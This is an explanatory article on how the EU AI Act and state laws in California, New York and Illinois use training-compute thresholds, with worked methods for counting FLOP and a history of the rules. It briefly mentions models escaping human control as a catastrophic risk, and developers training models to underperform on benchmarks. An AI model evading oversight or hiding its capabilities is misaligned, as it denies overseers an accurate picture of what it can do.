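# Training compute thresholds, disclosure duties and technical standards in AI regulation

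## What training compute is and which laws use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have used that total to decide which models to regulate. They reason that models built with more computation tend to be more capable, and that the most capable models could do the most damage. A developer whose model passes a set number of operations takes on legal duties, mainly to publish information about the model and about how the company handles severe risks. The EU's AI Act and a California statute already work this way, and statutes in New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027.

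### What the number counts

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal places. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Each step in the exponent multiplies the total by ten, so a threshold of 10^25 is a tenth of 10^26.

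A FLOP total measures how much computation has been done. FLOP per second measures speed, and engineers use it to describe chips and clusters (large groups of chips wired together to work on one job). A cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP per second, running at full speed, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^26 in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A slower cluster can reach the same total if it runs for long enough, so a law that counts total operations also covers developers who train for longer on slower clusters. A law based on speed covers the owner of a large cluster even if nobody has trained anything on it yet.

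A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them in stages, each of which adds to the total number of operations. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of that data. Next comes post-training, which includes fine-tuning on smaller sets of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software reinforces whatever scored well. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. It also uses FLOP, a great many for a popular model, but they don't count toward the training total.

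American state law defines the total in the same way. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the 10^26 threshold even though neither stage reaches it alone. Whether the total includes other compute, such as that used for abandoned runs or to generate training data with another model, is open to argument. The state laws also differ slightly from the AI Act because they count integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) as well as floating-point operations, while the Act's threshold mentions only the latter. Most writers use FLOP for both.

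### Thresholds, disclosure duties and standards

A compute threshold only determines which developers a law covers, so lawmakers pair it with a disclosure duty, which requires those developers to publish information or file it with a government office. They often add a technical standard, which is an agreed written description of how to do a job properly, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities.

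SB 53 combines a training compute threshold, disclosure duties and a reference to technical standards. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out its protocols for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. That clause doesn't specify any standards, so the developer chooses which ones to use.

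The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. European law relies most heavily on standards. Regulators presume that a company complies with the law if it follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

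### Where the numbers came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy as a temporary measure. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on what the order called dual-use foundation models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the order's two definitions. One described models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights), that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples of such tasks were helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. A company and a regulator could disagree for a long time about whether a model met this definition.

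The other definition was a compute threshold that was to apply until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was primarily biological sequences, such as DNA. The biological threshold is a thousandth of the general one, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous in its own field at a much smaller scale. Biden's order also set a threshold for computing clusters, at 10^20 operations per second.

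The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required companies to report regularly on models and clusters above the thresholds, but never finalised it. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the federal thresholds lapsed.

California, New York and Illinois all use the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order, and they define catastrophic risk through dangers close to those in the order: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of a developer or user. None of the state laws kept the order's separate threshold for biological models. A biology model trained with a total of 10^24 FLOP would have fallen under the federal reporting duty in 2024, but no state frontier law covers it now.

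The EU AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, and uses it for a different purpose. *Article 51* covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It defines a class of these models "with systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could spread through the European market. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds this threshold, although the provider may argue otherwise.

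*Legal Considerations* contrasts the US and European thresholds. Under the numerical definition in Biden's order, passing 10^26 was necessary and sufficient for a general-purpose model to trigger the reporting duty. In Europe, passing 10^25 is sufficient but not necessary, subject to the provider's right to contest the presumption. The Commission could designate a model at 10^24 FLOP on other grounds. The criteria in an annex to the Act include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users.

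A second European figure, 10^23 FLOP, appears in guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, not in Article 51. The Commission treats it as an indication that a model is general-purpose at all, and so subject to basic duties such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. The match with Biden's figure for biological models seems to be a coincidence.

In California, the dispute was over what criterion to pair with the compute threshold. *Legal Considerations* traces the definitions used in 2024 in Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law. The version that the state Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Under the second test, a developer that matched those models with only 3 × 10^25 operations would still have had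 to comply. The test was meant to account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency, since a fixed threshold would cover fewer of the capable models as less compute was needed to train them.

Critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly replaced the performance test with a cost floor. A model now had to both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than 100 million dollars to train at market prices for cloud computing. The cost floor made no difference at first, because a run of that size cost more than 100 million dollars anyway. But computation gets cheaper, and once a run of just over 10^26 operations cost 80 million dollars, the bill would not have covered the resulting model. The final bill also covered fine-tuned versions of covered models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost over 10 million dollars. From 2027 a state agency would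 have set the operation counts, but changing the dollar figures would have required another statute.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, summarises his concerns that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. In his veto message, he also objected to thresholds of this kind, writing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be equally or more dangerous.

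Newsom then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener turned its recommendations into SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis describes the new bill as much narrower than its predecessor, relying on transparency to hold developers accountable. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared that year's bills in California, New York and Michigan and noted that all of them departed from SB 1047's most disputed provisions, including liability for AI developers.

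SB 53 kept the compute threshold, so it does not really address the governor's complaint about small models. The legislature partly conceded this in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require another law. SB 53 did change the financial test from the cost of a training run to the company's revenue, in keeping with the legislature's stated wish to spare smaller companies.

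New York made the same switch by amending a law it had already passed. The New York State Senate's text of the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She signed the amended Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments replaced the whole article with one that uses California's definition of a frontier model and its revenue test almost word for word.

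### The law as it stands in December 2026

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Date in force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, indicative only | None | 2 August 2025 | Applies |
| EU AI Act: models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None | 2 August 2025 | Applies |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | 1 January 2026 | In force |
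| New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | 1 January 2027 | Enacted; registration open |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Signed 6 July 2026; not yet in force |

Anyone who checks the Illinois entry against the legislature's website will find the threshold printed as "1026". The superscript has dropped out.

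The revenue test applies only to companies that already have a frontier model or have begun to train one. A retailer with billions in sales and no such model has no duties under these laws. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on revenue of 50 million dollars is a frontier developer, and must publish a basic report on each model it deploys and report serious safety incidents. If its revenue exceeds 500 million dollars, it becomes a large frontier developer and must also publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates, so a small laboratory that belongs to a very large company counts as large. Short accounts of these laws tend to omit one of the two conditions. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, for instance, defines the companies New York covers by revenue alone, whereas the amended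 text from the New York State Senate applies the heavier duties only to companies that meet both the frontier-model and revenue conditions.

Illinois has the most complicated calendar. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law and the first to require outside safety audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists a disclosure statement to the state and whistleblower protections from January 2027, and the framework and audits from January 2028. But the statute postpones only the framework and the audit, so developers should also expect to report safety incidents, and to publish the basic report when they deploy a model, from the start of 2027.

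The shared definitions also differ on intention. California and New York treat a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training and intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Illinois doesn't mention intention and covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with computing power above the threshold. A developer halfway through a large run is plainly covered in California and New York, but a lawyer could argue that it is not yet covered in Illinois, because Illinois defines a frontier model in the past tense, as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

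National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York has opened its registration portal and that DIGIT, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, will run the scheme. The department has directed large frontier developers to register by 1 January 2027. California's law has been in force the longest of the state statutes. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and the law firm Alston & Bird confirms that it took effect at the start of 2026.

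The European threshold covers many more models than the American one, which is ten times higher. Sexton, drawing on counts by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts at least 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 and only a handful above 10^26. Both figures will have grown since. Very few models had reached the European threshold when negotiators agreed on it in December 2023.

It is debatable how far the state laws amount to a national rule. Dunne (2026), writing after the Illinois signing, thinks the laws look deliberately coordinated, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine goes further and calls the result a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. That seems right about what large companies will do, but it depends on the three legislatures keeping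 the same definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Sexton found no federal regulation of frontier model development as of May 2026, though bills are pending in Congress. California could be the first of the three states to change its definitions. Its Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to do so by 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

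## How a developer counts its training compute

A developer has to estimate a model's training compute, because no instrument records it directly. The developer decides which computation to include, then works out the total from figures it has, such as chip hours or the size of the model. The most detailed official instructions are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them. California and New York define the total in a sentence and leave the method to the developer.

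### What goes into the total

The European Commission uses two totals. The narrow total includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market) compares this total with the 10^23 FLOP figure for general-purpose models. The broad total, which the Commission calls cumulative training compute, determines whether a model passes 10^25 FLOP, and it generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a company uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to update weights and 5 × 10^22 to generate its own training text, the model is below the 10^23 figure even though the two amounts together exceed it, because only the compute used to update weights counts toward that figure.

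The broad total follows a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act, which gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts. Biden's executive order had no such passage, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that this left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the American threshold.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
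|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other updates to the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) | No |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No |
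| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

Synthetic data is training material that another model has produced. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other material on the internet. It also excludes experiments that improve the model only through what the researchers learned from them. The Commission describes its exclusions as examples and expects the list to change.

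### Counting by hardware

One way to reach a total is to work from the chips. The developer multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is the average utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reached. If the number of chips changes partway through, the developer calculates C for each period and adds the results.

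Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) made this calculation in *EngGPT2* for a language model built by the Italian company Engineering Group. Pre-training took about 235,000 chip hours on Nvidia's A100, which has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second, and the chips averaged 21% of that peak. Pre-training therefore used 235,000 × 3,600 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.21, or about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The chips ran at 14% of peak when the team trained on long documents and at 8% in a later stage on carefully selected data. Those stages and post-training bring the total to 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

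Utilisation is the input most likely to be wrong. The number of chips and the hours come from logs and the peak speed comes from a datasheet, but utilisation varies with the model, the cluster and the stage of training. The European Commission assumes 50% in both of its worked examples. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on a set of Turkish legal models, reports a median of about 20% on Nvidia H100s. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) applied the Commission's formula to a model they built at Thomson Reuters and got 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP. They used a separate utilisation figure for each stage, and their total was 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given.

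Developers also have to keep repeated work out of the utilisation figure. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. The Commission excludes the second calculation, so a developer that measures utilisation by how busy its chips were will overcount. Ciarfaglia and colleagues used model FLOPs utilisation, which avoids this because it includes only the operations that the model itself requires.

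### Counting by architecture

The other method uses the model's design instead of the hardware. Training repeats a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the software calculates how to adjust each weight to improve the prediction. Together these make one full pass. The developer multiplies the number of operations in a full pass by the number of full passes.

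For most language models there is a shortcut. They use a design called the transformer and read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense transformer, every token passes through all the weights, and the total is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

A developer can estimate training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations. One of the European Commission's examples is an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

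The shortcut leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. The Commission accepts the omission for "large" models, those with far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in that text. Any real language model meets this condition, since a twelfth of a million tokens is only about 83,000. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites sets a stricter condition, comparing that twelfth with the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) instead of its parameter count. The width is typically in the thousands or low tens of thousands, so 6PD can noticeably underestimate the compute used to train on very long documents.

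All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, so a developer that switches to lower precision has to count more operations for each hour of training.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, to try both methods. Its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, and the model card gives about 30.8 million H100 hours.

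The architecture-based method gives a total of 6 × (405 × 10^9 parameters) × (15.6 × 10^12 tokens), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nearly four times the European threshold and well below the American one.

The hardware method starts from 30.8 million chip hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 chip seconds. An H100's peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at full speed the chips would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Matching the architecture method's total of 3.8 × 10^25 requires utilisation of about 35%. That is plausible, but the 35% is derived from the architecture method's total, so the agreement is not an independent check. If some of the hours went on restarts or post-training, utilisation during pre-training itself must have been above 35%.

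With the Commission's 50% utilisation figure, the hardware total would be 5.5 × 10^25, and with the 20% in *Mecellem Models* it would be 2.2 × 10^25. Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold in every case. A model with totals a quarter as large would be above or below it depending on which utilisation figure its developer used.

### The deadline and the 30% margin

The European Commission expects a provider to estimate cumulative compute before the main pre-training run starts, reasoning that companies have to plan and allocate their chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. If it is below, the provider must track its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total exceeds the threshold or becomes likely to.

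The notification gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and describes how the provider reached it, including any approximations. Providers send the notification through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They must also document their assumptions, method and the uncertainty in the result.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar trigger in their work for the Commission's research centre, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies would give notice when they commit the resources for pre-training. They also wanted a clearer account of how certain a company must be that it will pass the threshold. The final guidelines require notification when a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet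 the threshold, which still leaves much to judgement.

A provider may use any method to estimate its training compute if, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. An acceptable estimate can therefore fall below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP even though the model exceeds it. For example, if a developer estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the 30% margin is 2.4 × 10^24, so the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25.

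The Commission tells providers to compare their estimate with the threshold without adding the margin of error, so this developer would monitor its compute and not notify. But the Act's presumption depends on the compute actually used. If a later count comes to 1.02 × 10^25, the extra duties apply from the moment the model passed 10^25, even though the first estimate was within the permitted error. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 leaves it uncertain whether the true figure is above the threshold; even at the upper end, it could be just below. A developer in that range would be sensible to refine its estimate or talk to the Commission early, because the Commission can fine a provider that should have notified and didn't.

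Two significant figures also suggest more precision than a 30% margin allows. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which assesses how much companies disclose about pre-training, asks for the final model's compute across all stages to one significant figure. That is closer to the accuracy most developers can achieve, but it is too coarse for a legal threshold, since 1.4 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^24 would both round to 1 × 10^25. In either format, the developer supplies the figure, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the AI Act nor Biden's order set up an independent technical way to verify it.

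### Synthetic data, reinforcement learning and abandoned runs

Generating synthetic data can account for most of a small model's training compute. Suppose a company uses a dense model of 400 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. Generating text requires only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, so this takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains a model of 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the trillion it kept, which takes another 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate the discarded text, because the company needed that text to find the good samples. The small model's total is therefore about 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating text accounts for more than nine tenths of it.

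The compute that trained the larger model doesn't count, because training a small model on the outputs of a large one is a form of distillation, and the Commission excludes the training of the parent model. Under the annex's wording, a company could also remove the 8 × 10^24 by making its synthetic data public, which would leave a total of 7.2 × 10^23 for the same model.

In reinforcement learning, the updates to the weights clearly count. The model's attempts at each task should also count under the general rule, since the model learns from them, although the annex doesn't mention them by name. It is less clear whether scoring the attempts counts. The Commission excludes the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that grades the attempts, but doesn't address the compute used to run one. Chen and colleagues had other language models grade the Thomson model's answers, with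 several calls per attempt just to extract the factual claims. Under the general rule, that grading counts because it contributed to the model's capabilities, though a developer could argue otherwise.

Some researchers would have left post-training out of the count. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that fine-tuning took little compute compared with pre-training. It noted an exception in Swift, a small robotics model whose fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. EngGPT2 fits the usual pattern, since post-training took 0.6% of its total compute. But a rule that ignored post-training would let a developer stay below the threshold by moving work into that stage.

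The annex doesn't directly mention abandoned training runs. If a developer stops a run, deletes the weights and starts again with a better design, the first run contributed only what the engineers learned from it, so the developer can probably leave it out. If the developer keeps the weights and continues from them, the earlier compute counts. It is less clear how to treat compute lost in a crash. If a cluster fails and the developer resumes from a copy of the model saved six hours earlier, the updates from those six hours are lost. A count based on chip hours will include the compute spent on them unless the developer subtracts it, but a count based on tokens will leave it out unless the developer counts the repeated tokens twice.

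### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into parts called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. EngGPT2, for example, has 16 billion parameters, but only about 3 billion are active for any one token. Ciarfaglia and colleagues trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens. The shortcut gives 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP if P is the number of active parameters and 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP if P is the total number of parameters. The Commission's 10^23 figure for general-purpose models lies between the two.

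The active parameter count is the right one to use, because parameters that a token doesn't pass through add no operations. It also gives a result reasonably close to the hardware total of 5.7 × 10^22. In April 2025 the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, published a draft of the guidelines. That draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, defined P as the number of parameters active in each forward pass. The final text defines P as the total number of parameters and correctly restricts the formula to dense models, but this leaves developers of mixture-of-experts models to use the general rule of multiplying passes by operations per pass. If they put the total parameter count into the formula, their answer will be several times too high.

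Ciarfaglia and colleagues classify EngGPT2 as a general-purpose model, even though their own total for its training compute is below 10^23. The guidelines allow this because the threshold is only indicative, and a capable model below it can still qualify.

### Models built from other models

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's life. A provider that releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later spends 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning therefore has a model at 1.1 × 10^25, and has to notify. The Commission wants monitoring to continue throughout the model's life, though a provider might object that the recital covers only work "prior to deployment". Compute is also added together when models are merged, so averaging the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP produces a model that counts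 as 1.2 × 10^25.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A law firm that fine-tunes the model on its own contracts will use far less. The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

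A company that modifies a model often doesn't know how much compute went into the original. If it can't estimate the figure, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. These limits are usually lower than the ones they replace, so a company without an estimate will usually become a provider at a lower level of compute.

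The Thomson model shows how much the estimate of the original model's compute can matter. Chen and colleagues built Thomson from Qwen3.5, a mixture-of-experts model by the Chinese company Alibaba with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on 36 trillion tokens, the figure Ciarfaglia and colleagues give for the earlier Qwen3, the training took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Building Thomson from it took another 4.6 × 10^23, an eighth of that, so Thomson Reuters would not become a provider. If the company could not estimate Alibaba's compute, its limit would be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and Thomson would have used 14 times that. If someone wrongly counted all 397 billion parameters, the estimate for Qwen3.5 would be 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would appear to have systemic risk.

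A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its modification and the data it used, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. In *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final texts, the law firm Orrick expects original providers to review their licences as a result, for example to obtain performance information about modified versions.

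The American statutes have no equivalent of the one-third rule. SB 53 counts the compute for fine-tuning and other material modifications that the developer makes to a preceding model, and so does the amended RAISE Act. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 had no clause on fine-tuning, but it covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. The amendments removed the distillation clause, and neither statute now addresses distillation separately.

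Neither state gives a figure for what makes a modification material, but both define a frontier developer by the compute the company itself has used or intends to use. A company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to a model someone else trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would therefore probably not be covered, even though the resulting model is well above the threshold.

### What changed after the consultation

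The AI Office's draft set the figure for general-purpose models at 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the final one. Both versions assume, following another recital in the Act, that a model with a billion parameters and a large amount of training data is general-purpose. For the draft, the AI Office looked at four models of roughly that size, trained with between 3 × 10^21 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. For the final text, the European Commission dropped the two smallest because non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research, and added six others, all trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. One of the additions has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens. The figure therefore rose tenfold almost entirely because officials changed which models they treated as typical.

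The rule on modifications changed more. The draft set the limit at a third of the threshold for everyone, so anyone who used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model would have become a provider. A company whose modification brought a model's combined compute above 10^25 FLOP would also have taken on the systemic-risk duties, however little compute it had added.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that a small company could cross the threshold by making a trivial change to a model just below it, and that companies might avoid minor safety improvements for that reason. The final guidelines leave out the rule that raised this objection, but this creates a gap. A company can add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, which is less than a third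 of the original compute, and produce a model above 10^25. Nobody then has systemic-risk duties for that model unless the Commission intervenes.

The same submission asked for three other changes. The first was to raise the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26, which the Commission couldn't do in guidelines because it requires a delegated act, a measure that amends details of the law. The second was to leave synthetic data out of the count, because, the submission said, developers can't isolate the compute used to generate the portion that ends up in the training set. The Commission excluded only public synthetic data. The third was to let companies use any sound estimate, since the submission argued that no standard method of counting exists. On this point the final text moved much closer to industry's position, with a free choice of method and the 30% margin.

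The draft had accepted approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%. This limit was unrealistic, since the two counting methods differed by roughly 7% in the draft's own first example. There, the AI Office calculated 1.98 × 10^22 for one model by architecture and about 2.1 × 10^22 by hardware.

The Commission's final guidelines require a provider to estimate its cumulative training compute before the run. The draft required only an estimate of pre-training compute at that point and left the rest until later. A developer planning 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning could have started without notifying under the draft, but has to notify first under the final guidelines.

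Other respondents disagreed about whether to count compute at all. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) warned that a rigid compute threshold would create legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covers. AFME, which represents financial firms, accepted compute as the best available measure of a modification but wanted an exemption for models fine-tuned for narrow tasks. The Commission kept compute as the measure and did not generally exempt narrow fine-tuning, though raising the limit will have removed most of the cases that worried AFME.

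### Estimates by outsiders

People outside the company use the same two formulas with less reliable inputs. Epoch AI, whose counts of models above 10^25 FLOP appear in Sexton's account, publishes estimates for many closed models. The developers of these models withhold the weights and usually the training details, so Epoch AI infers the missing numbers from public information. It labels its estimates with confidence levels, the lowest of which is "speculative".

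The errors can be large. Suppose a journalist learns that a company ran 5,000 H100s for 60 days. At full speed that would be 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20% utilisation the total is 5.1 × 10^24, about half the European threshold, and at 50% it is 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. An outsider working from the architecture may not know the number of training tokens or active parameters. For a model like Qwen3.5, using total instead of active parameters multiplies the result by 23.

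In its response to the consultation, the German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe reasonably complained that the numbers the formula needs are often unavailable. It used a rumoured figure of about 8 billion parameters for OpenAI's o4-mini, and offered the model as an example of a capable system that could fall below the draft's threshold. The example doesn't support that point even if the rumour is true. The institute calculated that o4-mini would need at least 4 × 10^11 training tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP, but the formula gives about half that. Either amount is small by current standards, and a model of that size trained on a trillion tokens would reach 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

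These errors carry over into counts of how many models exceed a threshold. A model estimated at 2 × 10^26 FLOP would still be above the EU threshold of 10^25 if the estimate were five times too high. For a model that Epoch AI estimates at 1.2 × 10^25, only the developer can know whether it exceeds the threshold.

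## The case for compute as a first filter

The best-known defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk and want regulators to use it as a first filter, to find the few models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then decide what to do about those models on better evidence than a compute estimate, which may be 30% out and can't show how dangerous a model is.

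### What compute offers a regulator

Heim and Koessler's argument starts from scaling laws, the observed relationships between a model's training compute and its loss (a measure of its errors in predicting data). As developers add compute, data and parameters, loss falls fairly smoothly. Models with lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because criminals can put them to worse uses and because more people depend on them when they fail. Heim and Koessler accept that all three links, from compute to loss, loss to capability and capability to risk, are imperfect.

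Supporters of compute thresholds prefer compute as a starting point largely because of timing. A developer can calculate it from the training plan, before there is a model to test. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts most weight on this point. Governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release, and by then someone may have misused it or stolen the weights.

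Capabilities can also arrive unexpectedly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic before scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. Even if they are right, all-or-nothing scoring is what matters for many dangerous tasks, since a recipe for a toxin either works or doesn't. It therefore makes sense to look harder at any model trained on a scale nobody has tried before.

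Compute is also difficult to reduce without losing capability. If a developer keeps the same design and training method but stops at 9 × 10^25 operations to stay under an American threshold, it gets a somewhat weaker model. A benchmark is easier to game, because a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the underlying skill. Outsiders could also check compute. Cloud companies already bill by the chip hour, so they hold much of the information needed to calculate a total, and they could share it without revealing the model's design or data. Biden's order directed American cloud companies to report on foreign customers who trained large models, but not on American customers. Trump has since revoked the order.

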